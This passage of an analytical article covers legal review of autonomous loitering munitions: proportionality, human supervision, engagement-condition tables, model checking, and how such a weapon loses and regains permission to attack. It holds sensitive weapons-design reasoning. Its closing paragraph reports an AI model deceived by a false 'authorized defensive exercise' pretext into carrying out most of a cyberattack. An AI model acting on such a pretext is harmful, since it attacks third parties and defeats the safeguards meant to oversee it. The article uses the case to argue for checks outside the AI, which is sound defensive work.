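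Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on soldiers' ability to choose otherwise, rather than on their kindness. This is their answer to the usual reply that soldiers also feel anger and fear, and sometimes kill people whom the law protects. They concede that if a machine greatly reduced suffering, that benefit might outweigh their objection, and that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken it. They also find it difficult to say that existing law bans these weapons, though they see some support in human rights law for requiring human control.

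So this argument would not normally make the munition fail its legal review, but the review could easily overlook whether the munition should wait for people to leave before it strikes. An operator with a working camera link might let a radar's crew walk away before destroying the truck, because the truck was what mattered. The munition will dive at once unless someone decided at the design stage that it should wait.

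### Proportionality

Proportionality is harder to settle early than the identity of the target, since both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change during the flight. Planners can still estimate how many people the warhead would endanger at different places in the box, set a limit on that number, and exclude the places that exceed it.

As an illustration, suppose that fragments endanger anyone within 50 metres of the truck. The danger area is then a circle of a little under 0.008 square kilometres. It would contain 0.16 people on average in farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, and about 24 in a town with 3,000 per square kilometre.

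Suppose the town fills 2 of the box's 200 square kilometres. Averaged over the whole box, the density is about 50 people per square kilometre, or 0.4 people per strike. A planner with a ceiling of one person per strike could use this average to approve the entire box, including streets where a strike would endanger 24. The ICRC insists that the judgment cover every possible strike, which rules out this averaging. The planner has to apply the ceiling to the worst place the munition could reach, which here means moving the eastern edge of the box away from the town.

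Even a properly set ceiling on expected casualties can only rule out attacks, not authorize them, because harm below it may still be excessive if the target has little military value that day. The ICRC proposes confining these weapons to places without civilians rather than setting a maximum number of expected casualties.

The military advantage can change too. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons that attack radars as part of a larger operation against an enemy's air defences. The attacker may then judge the value of each strike in light of the whole operation. But if headquarters cancels the air raid half an hour into the munition's flight, destroying one radar may be worth much less, and operators cannot update a munition that has no data link. Planners can reduce this risk by setting the munition's permission to attack to expire when the raid is due to end, even if it has fuel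 left.

They cannot know in advance who will have entered the area by the time of the attack. A bus may stop beside the truck, or a farmer may bring in ten workers for the harvest. Sari sees three ways to comply with the proportionality rule once the weapon has chosen its target. People can make the assessment using pictures the weapon sends back, which takes time and a working link. Software can make it, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that present systems lack the judgment to do so. Or the designers can have the weapon break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids having to weigh civilian harm against military advantage but makes the weapon less useful.

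Breaking off looks like the best choice for the munition when its link is down, but it relies on the camera detecting civilians. If smoke hides the bus, the camera detects none, just as it would in an empty field. The designers would have to make the attack require a clear view of the surroundings as well as the absence of a warning. Sari adds that breaking off protects buildings less easily than people, because in many places almost any strike risks some damage to civilian property.

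Nobody can finish comparing possible targets before an attack, either. When an attacker can choose between targets of similar military value, the law requires the one that endangers civilians least. A munition that attacks the first radar it finds cannot compare it with a second one standing alone in a field three kilometres away. If the designers let the munition search before choosing, they have to program how it ranks the two.

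### Which attacks need machine speed

Most of these problems come from the long gap between activation and attack, not from the speed of the attack. The two are easy to confuse, so the reviewer should work out how much time a person would really have.

A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 6.7 seconds after the ship first detects it at 2 kilometres. If a state required at least five seconds for a person to review each attack, the ship's gun would have 1.7 seconds left to fire, with the missile 500 metres away. Such a rule would need an exception for defence against incoming missiles and shells. The exception would do limited harm if the gun fired only at objects that move like missiles.

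The parked radar, by contrast, leaves time for human review. Suppose that its crew need ten minutes to pack up and leave, and that the munition detects the truck from 3 kilometres away and flies at 50 metres a second. It takes a minute to get there and can circle for several more. With a working link, a person has time to study the picture, check the map and ask someone else, so speed is no reason to leave the person out. If the link has failed, the person is absent because of a communications problem, which a faster computer would not solve.

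Some attacks on radars are urgent because the crew may transmit for twenty seconds and then hide, or because the radar may be guiding a missile towards a friendly aircraft. Planners who want the munition to act alone in such cases should say so and explain the consequences of waiting. According to the ICRC, they may also have to choose another weapon if a feasible alternative would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians. They should make this judgment during mission planning, because it is too late to switch weapons once the munition is diving.

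At the Geneva talks that ended on 4 September 2026, Singapore objected to Ireland's proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said this was impossible to put into practice because in air defence a person may have only seconds and could not intervene meaningfully. The delegate also thought the proposal contradicted the idea of autonomy. Israel's delegate went further and denied that the law requires a human determination for each use.

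Norway's delegate replied that the Irish wording did not demand constant direct control, but that people must be able to apply a legal judgment to the weapon at the time the law requires that judgment. Norway accepted that a decision before activation may sometimes be enough, but said the duty to take constant care can require a new assessment when circumstances change. The ICRC's delegate likewise said that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control of the machine.

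Singapore's objection is convincing for the ship's gun, but it does not apply to a munition that circles for an hour. The practical difficulty with such a munition is keeping the link open, and its designers can have it hold fire when the link fails.

However, a link does not ensure effective supervision. Oktenli's complaint about weapons that finish before anyone can intervene also applies when one person has too much to watch. Suppose an army launches forty of these munitions under one operator, and ten of them find a possible target within the same minute. The operator has six seconds for each, which would satisfy a five-second minimum but is hardly enough to locate the target on a map. A reviewer who reads that a human supervises every attack should ask how many attacks that person may have to judge at once, and what the munitions do while they wait for a decision.

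## Writing engagement logic so that a lawyer can check it

A reviewer can learn what the munitions do while they wait for an operator's decision only if the developer has written it down. The source code contains the answer, but few lawyers can read it, and companies may not want to share it. Gerald Mako observes in *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that proprietary algorithms limit how thoroughly the US government can examine commercial software in its weapons reviews. The buyer should therefore specify in the contract what the developer must hand over.

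*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems. A buyer can reword each question as a "shall statement", a testable contractual requirement. For instance, a question about whether the munition might stray could become "the munition shall not attack outside its area".

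### What the developer hands over

The main document is a list of action classes, which for the munition are navigate, search, track, nominate a target and attack. For each class, the developer states the conditions under which the software may act, the source of each condition, and what the weapon does when the software cannot determine whether a condition holds. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling software agents, marks each type of action as permitted, prohibited or unspecified. The "unspecified" label is useful in a draft because it shows the lawyer which actions still need a decision, but in a finished weapon any unspecified action should count as prohibited.

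Navigation needs few conditions because the munition must always be able to fly away, while attack needs the most. All figures in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | What must be true before an attack | Source | If the munition cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | The receiver has matched the signal to a listed radar, and the camera shows a radar truck at the same spot | Law: distinction and the duty to verify | Keep tracking and ask the operator |
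| Area | The truck is at least 100 metres inside the box | Mission orders; the legal assessment covered only the box | Hold fire |
| Time | Less than 60 minutes have passed since activation | Mission orders; the legal assessment covered only that hour | Treat the hour as over and end the mission |
| Position accuracy | The estimated error is under 20 metres | Safety and engineering | Hold fire, and treat the area and any nearby protected sites as unknown too |
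| Age of evidence | The signal is under 30 seconds old and the image under 2 seconds old | Engineering, in support of the duty to verify | Discard the evidence and look again |
| People and protected sites | The camera has a clear view of the 50 metres around the truck and shows nobody there; no site on the no-strike list is within 300 metres | Law and rules of engagement | Hold fire and ask the operator |
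| Remaining attacks | The munition has not used its one authorized attack | Mission orders | Treat the attack as used |
| Abort orders | The link has worked within the last 5 seconds, and no abort order has arrived since launch | Law: the duty to cancel an unlawful attack; mission orders | Hold fire until the link returns |

The source of each condition matters because someone will eventually want to loosen one, perhaps after the munition has failed to attack several good targets. A commander may change the hour or the box within the limits of the legal assessment, but may not drop the target profile. A lawyer, as well as the engineers, should see any proposal to raise the 20-metre limit, because the conditions on area and protected sites depend on it. In Sari's terms for verification, the age limit belongs to reliability assessment, while the match between camera and receiver helps with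 individuation.

The developer must also state when the munition checks these conditions. A dive from 500 metres away takes ten seconds at 50 metres a second, long enough for somebody to walk round the truck. The munition should keep checking until it can no longer turn away. If it turns away, the lawyer needs to know whether the aborted dive counts as its one attack.

### Checking every combination

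Eight yes-or-no conditions give 256 possible combinations. A spreadsheet can list them all, and a lawyer can filter the list for rows in which the munition may attack. There should be exactly one such row, with "yes" in all eight columns.

The filter becomes useful when someone adds an exception. Suppose an engineer decides that a strong match on both sensors makes up for a poor position fix. The list now contains another row that allows an attack, with "no" for position accuracy and "yes" for everything else. But the "yes" for area in that row is unreliable, because the software calculated it from the poor position fix.

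A points system would allow more exceptions of this kind. If the munition could attack whenever at least seven of the eight conditions were met, nine rows would allow an attack, including one in which the operator has ordered an abort. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which concerns high-risk AI agents, recommends separate gates instead, so that a good result on one condition cannot offset a failure on another.

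The list of combinations soon grows too long to read as conditions are added. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 1,048,576 combinations, which would take a lawyer about twelve days of nonstop reading at one per second. If "unknown" is allowed as a third answer, eight conditions give 6,561 combinations instead of 256, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

A list of combinations also shows only single moments, not the order of messages. Suppose an early draft of the abort condition had read "the operator's latest message is not an abort order". Every row would look correct, but the munition could still attack after an abort order if the control station then sent a routine message to test the link, because the routine message would be the latest one.

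Model checking deals with both problems. A model checker is a program that starts from the weapon's state at launch and finds every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, until there are no new ones. It checks each state against a rule that should always hold. If a state breaks the rule, the model checker prints, in order, the events that led to it, and a lawyer can follow them without knowing how the program works. For the early draft, it would print "abort order, routine message, attack".

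The developer should prove at least these properties of the munition:

- It never attacks in any state unless the truck is inside the box and the munition's position is accurate.
- It never attacks in any state that follows an abort order.
- Changing any answer from "yes" to "unknown" never turns a refusal into an attack.

Sandia National Laboratories uses the term "always/never" for requirements of this sort in high-consequence control systems. A munition that could never attack would satisfy every such requirement, so the developer should also check that at least one route from launch leads to a permitted attack.

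The technique is old and has found serious faults in real military documents. *Feasibility of Model Checking Software Requirements* (Sreemani and Atlee, 1996) applied it to the software requirements of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft. The requirements had three interacting parts and 69 input conditions, and their writers had listed five properties worked out by hand. The checker settled each property within 10 to 15 minutes of computing time and found that an important one was false. Under the requirements, the aircraft could fire a weapon at a target's coordinates while its own position was known to be inaccurate. The munition's exception has the same fault. The study examined written requirements, so it does not show that any aircraft ever did this.

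In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998) examined a contractor's draft requirements for a US military weapons control panel. The draft stated six safety properties in careful prose, but the team judged that nobody could realistically check them by reading, because each depended on definitions scattered through the document. They rewrote the draft as tables and ran a model checker, which found a sequence of events that could damage the weapons system. The work took slightly more than one person-week.

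They also had to deal with measurements, which can take endlessly many values. Their tools removed variables that had no bearing on a property and replaced exact numbers with ranges. For the munition, the checker can treat position errors of 12 and 13 metres the same way, because the rule only requires the error to be under 20.

Checking can take much longer. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) cites an uncrewed aircraft project in which checking four properties took four days. Even that would be a small delay in a weapons programme if the lawyer asks for the proof before the design is final.

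### What a proof leaves out

A proof of the engagement logic covers what the munition does with the reports it receives, but not whether those reports are true. If the recognition software reports a grain lorry as a radar truck, and the receiver picks up a real radar close behind it, the munition may attack the lorry without violating any proved property. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals may cause the munition to calculate a wrong position and a small estimated error. Only tests can show how often such errors happen.

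The program may also differ from the document the lawyer read. The A-7E and control panel studies checked requirements, which programmers still had to turn into code. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommends that the law require producers to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Meeting this requirement would be hard for a whole weapon, but much easier for a small program that contains only the eight conditions and can block the command to attack. Mako describes a similar safeguard, called runtime assurance, in which a monitor keeps the main software within limits that testers have validated. If the monitor relies on the same camera software, it will still accept that software's mistakes.

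A model checker also cannot detect a missing condition. If the developer had included listed buildings but left out people, the munition would still pass every check above. The lawyer can catch this omission by going through the legal duties and checking that a row of the table implements each one. A lawyer is better placed to do this than an engineer, and should probably do it before anyone pays for a proof.

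### Turning law and orders into code

The munition's table consists of fixed rules, the oldest approach and the easiest to check. Each rule is narrow because it applies a limit that people have already chosen. Some researchers have tried to encode the law more directly.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write proportionality as a formula in which expected civilian harm divided by military advantage must not exceed a threshold. Any lawyer can read it, but the difficulty is in choosing the numbers, and there is no agreed unit for military advantage. If headquarters has cancelled the air raid that the munition was supporting, the advantage may be zero, and the software would have to divide by zero. Their system is hypothetical, and they do not claim that its parts are feasible. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing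 Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. Both papers can be right, because it is possible to write the formula without having the figures needed to apply it.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin presented a more ambitious design in 2008. Its "ethical governor" would sit between a robot's planning software and its weapon and block any action that broke constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Separating the check from the planning software was a good idea, and the small blocking program described above follows the same principle. But according to Nallur, the design left open how the software would decide whether an act was permissible, and no experiments had tested how well such robots chose between actions. Arkin and a colleague later tested a governor,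 but the test provides little evidence about air strikes because it used a care robot, which intervened when, for example, a patient with Parkinson's disease shouted or swore.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing rules of engagement and mission plans as "smart legal instruments", documents in which a paragraph of ordinary language can have a coded rule attached. A legal officer would review the document, and software would test each proposed action against that same document. The software could allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to a central control system. A machine-learning component could make the result stricter but could never turn a denial into permission. The paper limits coded rules to matters such as boundaries, thresholds and expiry times, and leaves questions of reasonableness in ordinary language.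 *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) explores the related idea of a contract in which people authorize a machine's future actions.

The main attraction for a reviewer is that each order appears beside the rule meant to carry it out. But the officer would have to understand both, because an approval would cover the code as well as the words. So far this is only a design, and its defence example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone. The authors leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They are running simulations to measure any reduction in harm but have not reported the results. They accept that commanders and legal officers must still judge distinction and proportionality, and that the weapon would still need an Article 36 review.

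A language model could also work from the orders as written. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives one a numbered list of ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. A lawyer could read the list in a minute but could not foresee everything the model might do with it. For a decision to attack, rules that are easy to read do not seem worth that loss of predictability.

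### Terms that resist encoding

Even outside war, some rules are too vague to encode. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses an attempt to check a drone's control system against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft. These rules are about 15,000 words long, and some passages can be read in several ways. The researchers encoded only some of the rules because encoding them all was impractical. The law of war contains terms that are harder to encode. When a term is too hard to encode, the reviewer can ask the developer to exclude a type of target, limit where and when the weapon operates, or require a person to decide.

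Doubt about a target's status is hard to encode because the score from recognition software measures how closely an image resembles the examples the software learned from. A score of 0.95 does not normally mean a 95 per cent chance that a truck is military, since a civilian weather radar on the same kind of truck might score as highly. If an enemy radar closely resembles a civilian one on both sensors, the safest choice is to remove the enemy radar from the munition's list of targets.

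*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for weapon software, includes a rule that the weapon tracks but does not attack a target that complies with a demand to surrender. That rule doesn't cover a radar crew that climbs out with raised hands, because the munition never demanded surrender. The munition's table instead forbids an attack if the camera shows anyone within 50 metres. Detecting a person is much easier than working out whether that person intends to surrender, and the 50-metre rule also protects farm workers. The enemy could exploit it by posting a soldier beside a radar, in which case the munition can refer the decision to its operator. The rule doesn't protect anyone still inside the truck, so the operator should watch for signs of surrender there too.

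Which precautions are feasible depends on what else the attacker could do at the time. Software can carry out a particular precaution, such as waiting for a road to clear, but not an instruction to do everything feasible, because the munition has no information about whether a camera drone is free or a smaller weapon is available. The commander's staff have to make that judgment when they plan the mission, which is another reason to keep the area small and the flight short.

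### Common drafting faults

A missing default is easy to overlook. Suppose the no-strike list fails to load before launch. A simple program searches the empty list, finds no hospital within 300 metres and returns "yes, clear". The developer should make the software distinguish an empty list from a missing one, and the lawyer should ask to see this tested. *Modeling And Specifying Requirements for Safety Critical Systems* (2013) reports an automated check of avionics requirements that found 17 missing cases in 36 definitions. The check took seconds to minutes, and according to the paper, human inspectors miss many such errors.

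Developers also use proxies, which are things the weapon can measure, in place of facts it cannot. "No abort order has arrived" is a proxy for "the operator still wants the attack". It fails when the link is down, so the table also requires a recent working link. A radar signal is a proxy for an enemy radar, and an enemy could exploit it by setting up a cheap transmitter beside a house. Developers cannot avoid proxies altogether, so for each one the lawyer should ask when the weapon could detect the proxy without the fact it stands for, and what the weapon would do then.

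Conflicts between rules can be hard to see in prose. The avionics check found 57 instances in which the same event could lead to more than one result, such as a switch to either of two navigation modes. Kwik and colleagues' formula for choosing between targets has a similar fault. It selects target X if X and Y offer similar military advantage and X endangers fewer civilians, and otherwise selects Y. The treaty rule behind it applies only when the advantages are similar. When they differ, the formula always picks Y, so swapping the labels changes which target it picks.

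Ranking the rules may not solve the problem. One checkpoint rule, ranked "critical", forbids force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. Another, ranked "high", limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects noncombatants are present. An engineer could misread the critical rule as permission to use force once hostile intent is confirmed, and that permission would then override the lower-ranked protection for noncombatants. The ranking also cannot settle a conflict between two critical rules, and six of the ten rules are critical. The lawyer should have the developer write every exception to a ban as a separate permission, state which rule prevails, and run the checks again.

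## Checking how a weapon loses and regains permissions

The eight conditions in the munition's table describe one moment, but whether they are met can change during an hour's flight. Smoke may drift across the camera's view, a hill may block the link, or the position estimate may get worse for a minute and then improve. When a condition fails, the munition loses its permission to attack. This loss is called a contraction, and regaining the permission is called a recovery.

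The table contains no rule for regaining a lost permission. Read literally, it lets the munition attack as soon as all eight answers are "yes", even if one was "no" a tenth of a second earlier. A model checker would report no error, because every state that permits an attack satisfies the table. The reviewer therefore needs the developer to specify how long and how clearly a condition must hold before a lost permission returns.

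### Four causes of a transition

The right rule for recovery depends on why the munition lost the permission. The rules in this table are illustrative.

| Cause of the loss | Example | When permission to attack may return |
|---|---|---|
| A person's order | The operator sends an abort order | Never on this flight |
| Evidence | Smoke hides the ground around the truck | After the view has stayed clear for a set time |
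| A lost link | The munition has had no contact with its operator for 5 seconds | After the link has held for a set time and the munition has collected any orders it missed |
| Expiry of time or area | The hour ends, or the truck drives out of the box | Time: never. Area: once the truck is well inside the box again |

The munition has no information about why an operator sent an abort order. A bus may have stopped beside the truck, or headquarters may have learned that the truck was a decoy. Better sensor readings would not resolve either concern, so no sensor reading should cancel a person's order. A lost link raises a related problem, since the operator may have sent an abort order during the outage.

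Two causes of losing a permission can also overlap. Suppose the link drops while the camera has a clear view, and smoke arrives before the link returns. The rule "when the link returns, restore the previous state" would then give the munition back a permission that was based on the clear view. Exhaustive checking can find this fault if the developer has included both events in the model.

The UN wording on modified mission parameters gives little help with recovery, so an American reviewer would look next at Directive 3000.09.

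### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that if the link failed or got worse, such a weapon would attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected.

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* no longer has a specific rule on what a weapon may do without its communications link. It lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, along with jamming and coding errors.

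The 2023 text changes less in practice than it seems to. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that did not meet the lost-link rule needed approval from senior officials. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to choose its own targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and will usually need the same approval. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also reads the new wording to mean that a weapon with an autonomous mode has to go through review (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). However, lawyers no longer have a plain design rule to check. Neither version contains a specific lost-link rule for the munition's designers, because the munition is autonomous from the start.

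The directive's more general rule is that a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must either end it or get further input from an operator. In 2012, the only limit was time. The 2023 text adds geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons with no limits on time and geography. A munition with no communications link cannot get an operator's input, so in that case it must end the engagement.

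It is less clear whether the munition needs an operator's input if it breaks off a dive, circles until its readings improve and dives at the same truck again. It does if the second dive continues the first engagement, but arguably doesn't if that dive starts a new one. The directive's glossary defines "unintended engagement" but not "engagement", so a developer could avoid the rule by counting every dive as a new engagement. The reviewer should have the developer state which events end an engagement, and should be suspicious if the answer is "any interruption".

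The directive also defines a "state transition matrix," which characterizes a system's ability to move from one operating state to another. It says that changes to this matrix after initial operational testing may require a new test of the whole system, so American testers should already have a list of transitions. The list would be useful to the lawyers, but the passage on testing does not require anyone to show it to them, so they need to request it.

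### Evidence for each action class

In his August article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli sets out four requirements for weapons that can lose and regain permissions. He first asks the developer to list, for every action class, what must currently be true before the software may act. The munition's table does this for attack, but the other classes need lists too, so that a fault removes only the permissions that depended on the failed evidence.

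A munition with a poor position fix should lose permission to nominate targets, or at least attach a clear warning to each report. Even if it only reports a truck's location and leaves the attack to others, an error of 300 metres in its own position might lead an artillery battery to fire at a farmhouse.

The reviewer needs a list of the actions that a label such as "degraded mode" permits, because the munition might still be able to attack in that mode. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, requires a degraded mode to set explicit limits on what the robot may do, rather than count as normal operation with poorer performance. Ramaswamy and Wang (2026), in *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, likewise keep a robot's permissions for actions, which they call gears, separate from the broader states that govern its autonomy.

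Oktenli next asks that the munition lose permissions immediately but regain them deliberately. He writes that "one clean frame should not automatically erase thirty seconds of corrupted evidence." Wrongly attacking is a much worse mistake than wrongly withholding an attack for a second, because the munition can usually attack a second later but can't undo an attack.

The developer still has to define "immediately". Suppose the software checks the camera's picture ten times a second, and even a healthy camera produces an unreadable picture in 5 per cent of checks. A ten-second dive includes 100 checks. If every unreadable picture cancelled the attack, and these failures were independent, the munition would complete only 0.6 per cent of its dives. Engineers would soon loosen the rule, and they might not tell a lawyer.

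The munition's table avoids this problem by accepting an image up to 2 seconds old, so a single unreadable picture does not end the dive. But a picture that shows a person beside the truck should end it at once. The written rule must therefore distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence, and the reviewer should check that the two-second allowance applies only to missing evidence.

### What aerospace engineers do

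Aircraft engineers already use runtime assurance, the kind of safeguard that Mako describes. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally operates the vehicle. If a monitor detects or predicts danger, it switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA's Langley Research Center, describe Simplex as an emerging way to use AI and other unverified software in safety-critical systems.

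This design can appeal to a lawyer because engineers focus their proof on the monitor and the simple controller, not on the complicated software. Monitoring can also be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a small mobile robot. The monitor averaged 0.028 milliseconds per decision, and its slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds.

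The munition also needs a safe fallback behaviour for when it loses permission to attack. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is supporting a person or holding something hazardous. If the munition never regains permission, it will eventually run low on fuel with a live warhead on board. The developer has to say where it will go and what will happen to the warhead, especially if a town is nearby.

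Runtime assurance is less helpful for checking how a weapon regains permissions. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a rule of thumb to decide when the advanced controller gets control back, on the ground that this choice "does not affect safety". That is reasonable for the systems it covers, because if the advanced controller takes over too early, the monitor can take control away again before any harm occurs.

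If a munition wrongly regains permission in the last second of a dive, withdrawing it again will be too late to stop the attack. A developer's Simplex-style proof may show only that the weapon loses permission when it should. The reviewer needs equally strong evidence that the weapon regains permission only when it should.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) found in simulation that a spacecraft's safety system that stayed in safe hold once triggered could suppress even a capable controller. The paper's remedy uses a statistical deadline for recovery and accounts for the controller's ability to adapt to a fault. With this remedy, the controller stayed autonomous 94.5 per cent of the time, and the safety system still caught failures to recover.

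Letting the munition keep a permission while the software diagnoses a fault seems a good approach for navigation, because the munition can correct a bad turn. It would be a bad approach for attack, because the munition would still be permitted to attack before the fault had been identified.

### Flickering and hysteresis

Suppose the munition's estimated position error keeps moving between 19 and 21 metres, across the 20-metre limit. Without a separate recovery rule, the munition loses and regains permission to attack several times a second, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. An operator cannot follow a display that changes so fast, and each brief permission gives the munition another chance to start a dive on poor evidence.

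The same thing happens in ordinary machines. Jäger and colleagues describe safety filters that switch on and off rapidly when a vehicle is close to a limit, which degrades its performance and wears out its moving parts.

The usual solution is hysteresis, which means requiring stronger or longer-lasting evidence to regain a state than to keep it. A thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that the boiler does not start and stop whenever the temperature passes 19. Similarly, the developer could withdraw the munition's permission when the position error reaches 20 metres and restore it only after the error has stayed below 12 metres for a second.

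*Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) gives a formula for when a robotic boat should switch between its three controllers. Each controller has a score, and lower is better. The boat switches only if the new controller's score, multiplied by (1 + h), is no higher than the current one's. The designers choose h, which must be positive. If h is 0.25, the new score must be at least 20 per cent lower, so a tiny advantage does not cause a switch.

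The boat's formula makes every switch harder, which would be wrong for a weapon. A weapon should regain permission slowly but always lose it quickly. If a developer reports that the munition "uses hysteresis", the reviewer still needs to know whether the delay applies in both directions.

Designers can also add a minimum wait. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps a vehicle under its safe controller until the vehicle has had time to stabilize, regardless of the latest reading. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for retail software, can remove all of the software's autonomy at once but restores it one level at a time. If the munition worked this way, it would regain permission to nominate targets before permission to attack, which would give an operator with a working link some warning.

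*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also limits how often a robot may try to recover by itself. The munition could have a similar limit, for instance two automatic recoveries per flight, after which only an operator could restore permission to attack. Each recovery is another chance for error, and repeated losses of permission suggest that the weapon is faulty or that someone is interfering with it.

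### What ten clean readings are worth

Waiting for several good readings may be less safe than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose smoke has made the camera unreliable. In this illustration, the software checks ten times a second whether the camera has a clear view, and in 10 per cent of checks it wrongly finds that it does.

If one clean check restores permission, the munition avoids a mistake only if all 30 checks in 3 seconds detect the smoke. Each check has a 0.9 probability of detecting it, so the probability that permission wrongly returns within 3 seconds is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent.

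If the munition needs ten clean checks in a row, the chance that ten particular checks are all wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. A run of ten can begin at any of the first 21 checks, so the chance of a wrong recovery within 3 seconds is about 2 in a billion. Over an hour of smoke, it is still only about 3 in a million.

A developer could report these numbers truthfully and still mislead the reviewer, because they depend on the errors being independent, meaning that one wrong reading doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. But two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same smoke, so software that misjudges one will probably misjudge the other.

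Suppose the camera is still wrong in 10 per cent of checks overall, but each falsely clean check has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The chance that ten falsely clean checks in a row wrongly restore permission within 3 seconds then rises from 2 in a billion to about 12 per cent. A reviewer cannot tell these two cases apart from a test report that gives only the average error rate.

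Because the errors are grouped in this way, a longer wait helps less than one might expect. An hour of smoke would produce about 360 separate runs of falsely clean readings. If the munition needed 50 clean checks in a row, which would take five seconds, it would still wrongly regain permission about twice an hour.

Deliberate interference is harder still to deal with. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile networks, explains that engineers can calculate risk from the rate of random errors, but an adversary's interference has no such rate. Using more readings does not make the calculation valid again. The munition needs some evidence that the enemy cannot easily influence.

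A second kind of sensor can help restore a lost permission if it fails for different reasons from the first and provides evidence about the same fact. Smoke that blocks the munition's camera does not affect its radio receiver, so the receiver can help confirm that a radar is still transmitting. But the receiver cannot detect a farm worker nearby. To restore the condition on people nearby, the munition would need a different sensor, such as a heat camera, and testers would have to check whether the same smoke or rain affects both cameras.

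A person can help too, especially if she has information the munition lacks. An operator who is also watching the picture from another drone can see the truck from a different side. If she sees only the munition's own picture, she may notice the smoke the software missed, but the same false image could also deceive her. Depending on the mission, Oktenli would accept good evidence that lasts, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator or a combination of these.

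### The cost of waiting

Ten checks take one second. The munition flies 50 metres in that time and has most of an hour of flight left, so the delay is trivial. For a ship that first detects an incoming missile at 2 kilometres, travelling at 300 metres a second, the same delay takes up about 15 per cent of the time before impact.

Oktenli therefore wants requirements to specify how to set a recovery rule, without fixing one number for every weapon. A short-range defensive gun under a mass attack needs a rule that restores permissions faster than the rule for a munition circling near civilians.

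Very strict rules can almost entirely prevent recovery. If we again assume that failures are independent, the healthy camera that produces an unreadable picture in 5 per cent of checks needs about 1.3 seconds on average to produce ten readable pictures in a row, but more than five minutes to produce 100. The developer should report how long a healthy weapon takes to recover, because soldiers will press for a looser rule if it almost never does.

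### Tying a permission to its evidence

Suppose smoke hides a radar truck that the munition has permission to attack, and when the smoke clears, a grain lorry has taken the truck's place. Attacking the lorry under the permission given for the truck would be a failure of individuation, in Sari's terms.

To prevent it, Oktenli would tie each permission to the evidence it was based on. The record of a permission would identify the sensor picture, the software version, the navigation solution, the target track (the software's continuous record of one object's movement) and the rules in force at the time. Just before the attack, the part of the system that carries out the command would compare this record with the present situation. If something important had changed, the permission would no longer be valid.

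Applied literally, this rule would stop the munition from ever attacking, because it receives a new picture every tenth of a second. The developer has to distinguish changes that only update the evidence from changes that cancel the permission. A new picture of the same truck in an unbroken track only updates the evidence. If the software loses the track and then finds a similar truck nearby, it should cancel the permission and start again, even if it is very probably the same truck.

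During a mission, the munition might also switch to a backup recognition program after a fault or receive a new no-strike list over the link. A truck that qualified as a target before either change may not qualify afterward, so the munition should repeat its checks. A restart needs similar care because it may erase the record of an abort order.

It also helps if permissions expire by themselves. If the monitor has to send a message to withdraw a permission, a broken connection inside the munition could leave the permission in place. The developer can instead make each permission expire after a fraction of a second unless the monitor renews it, so that the permission lapses if the monitor or the connection fails.

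### A check outside the recognition software

Oktenli separately proposes, in his June article for the Modern War Institute, putting the permission check outside the AI system, at the point where a command becomes an action, and preferably in hardware that the AI does not control. He cites an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers deceived an AI model by telling it that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of a cyberattack on about thirty organizations. Its safeguards failed because they relied on the same model that the attackers had deceived.

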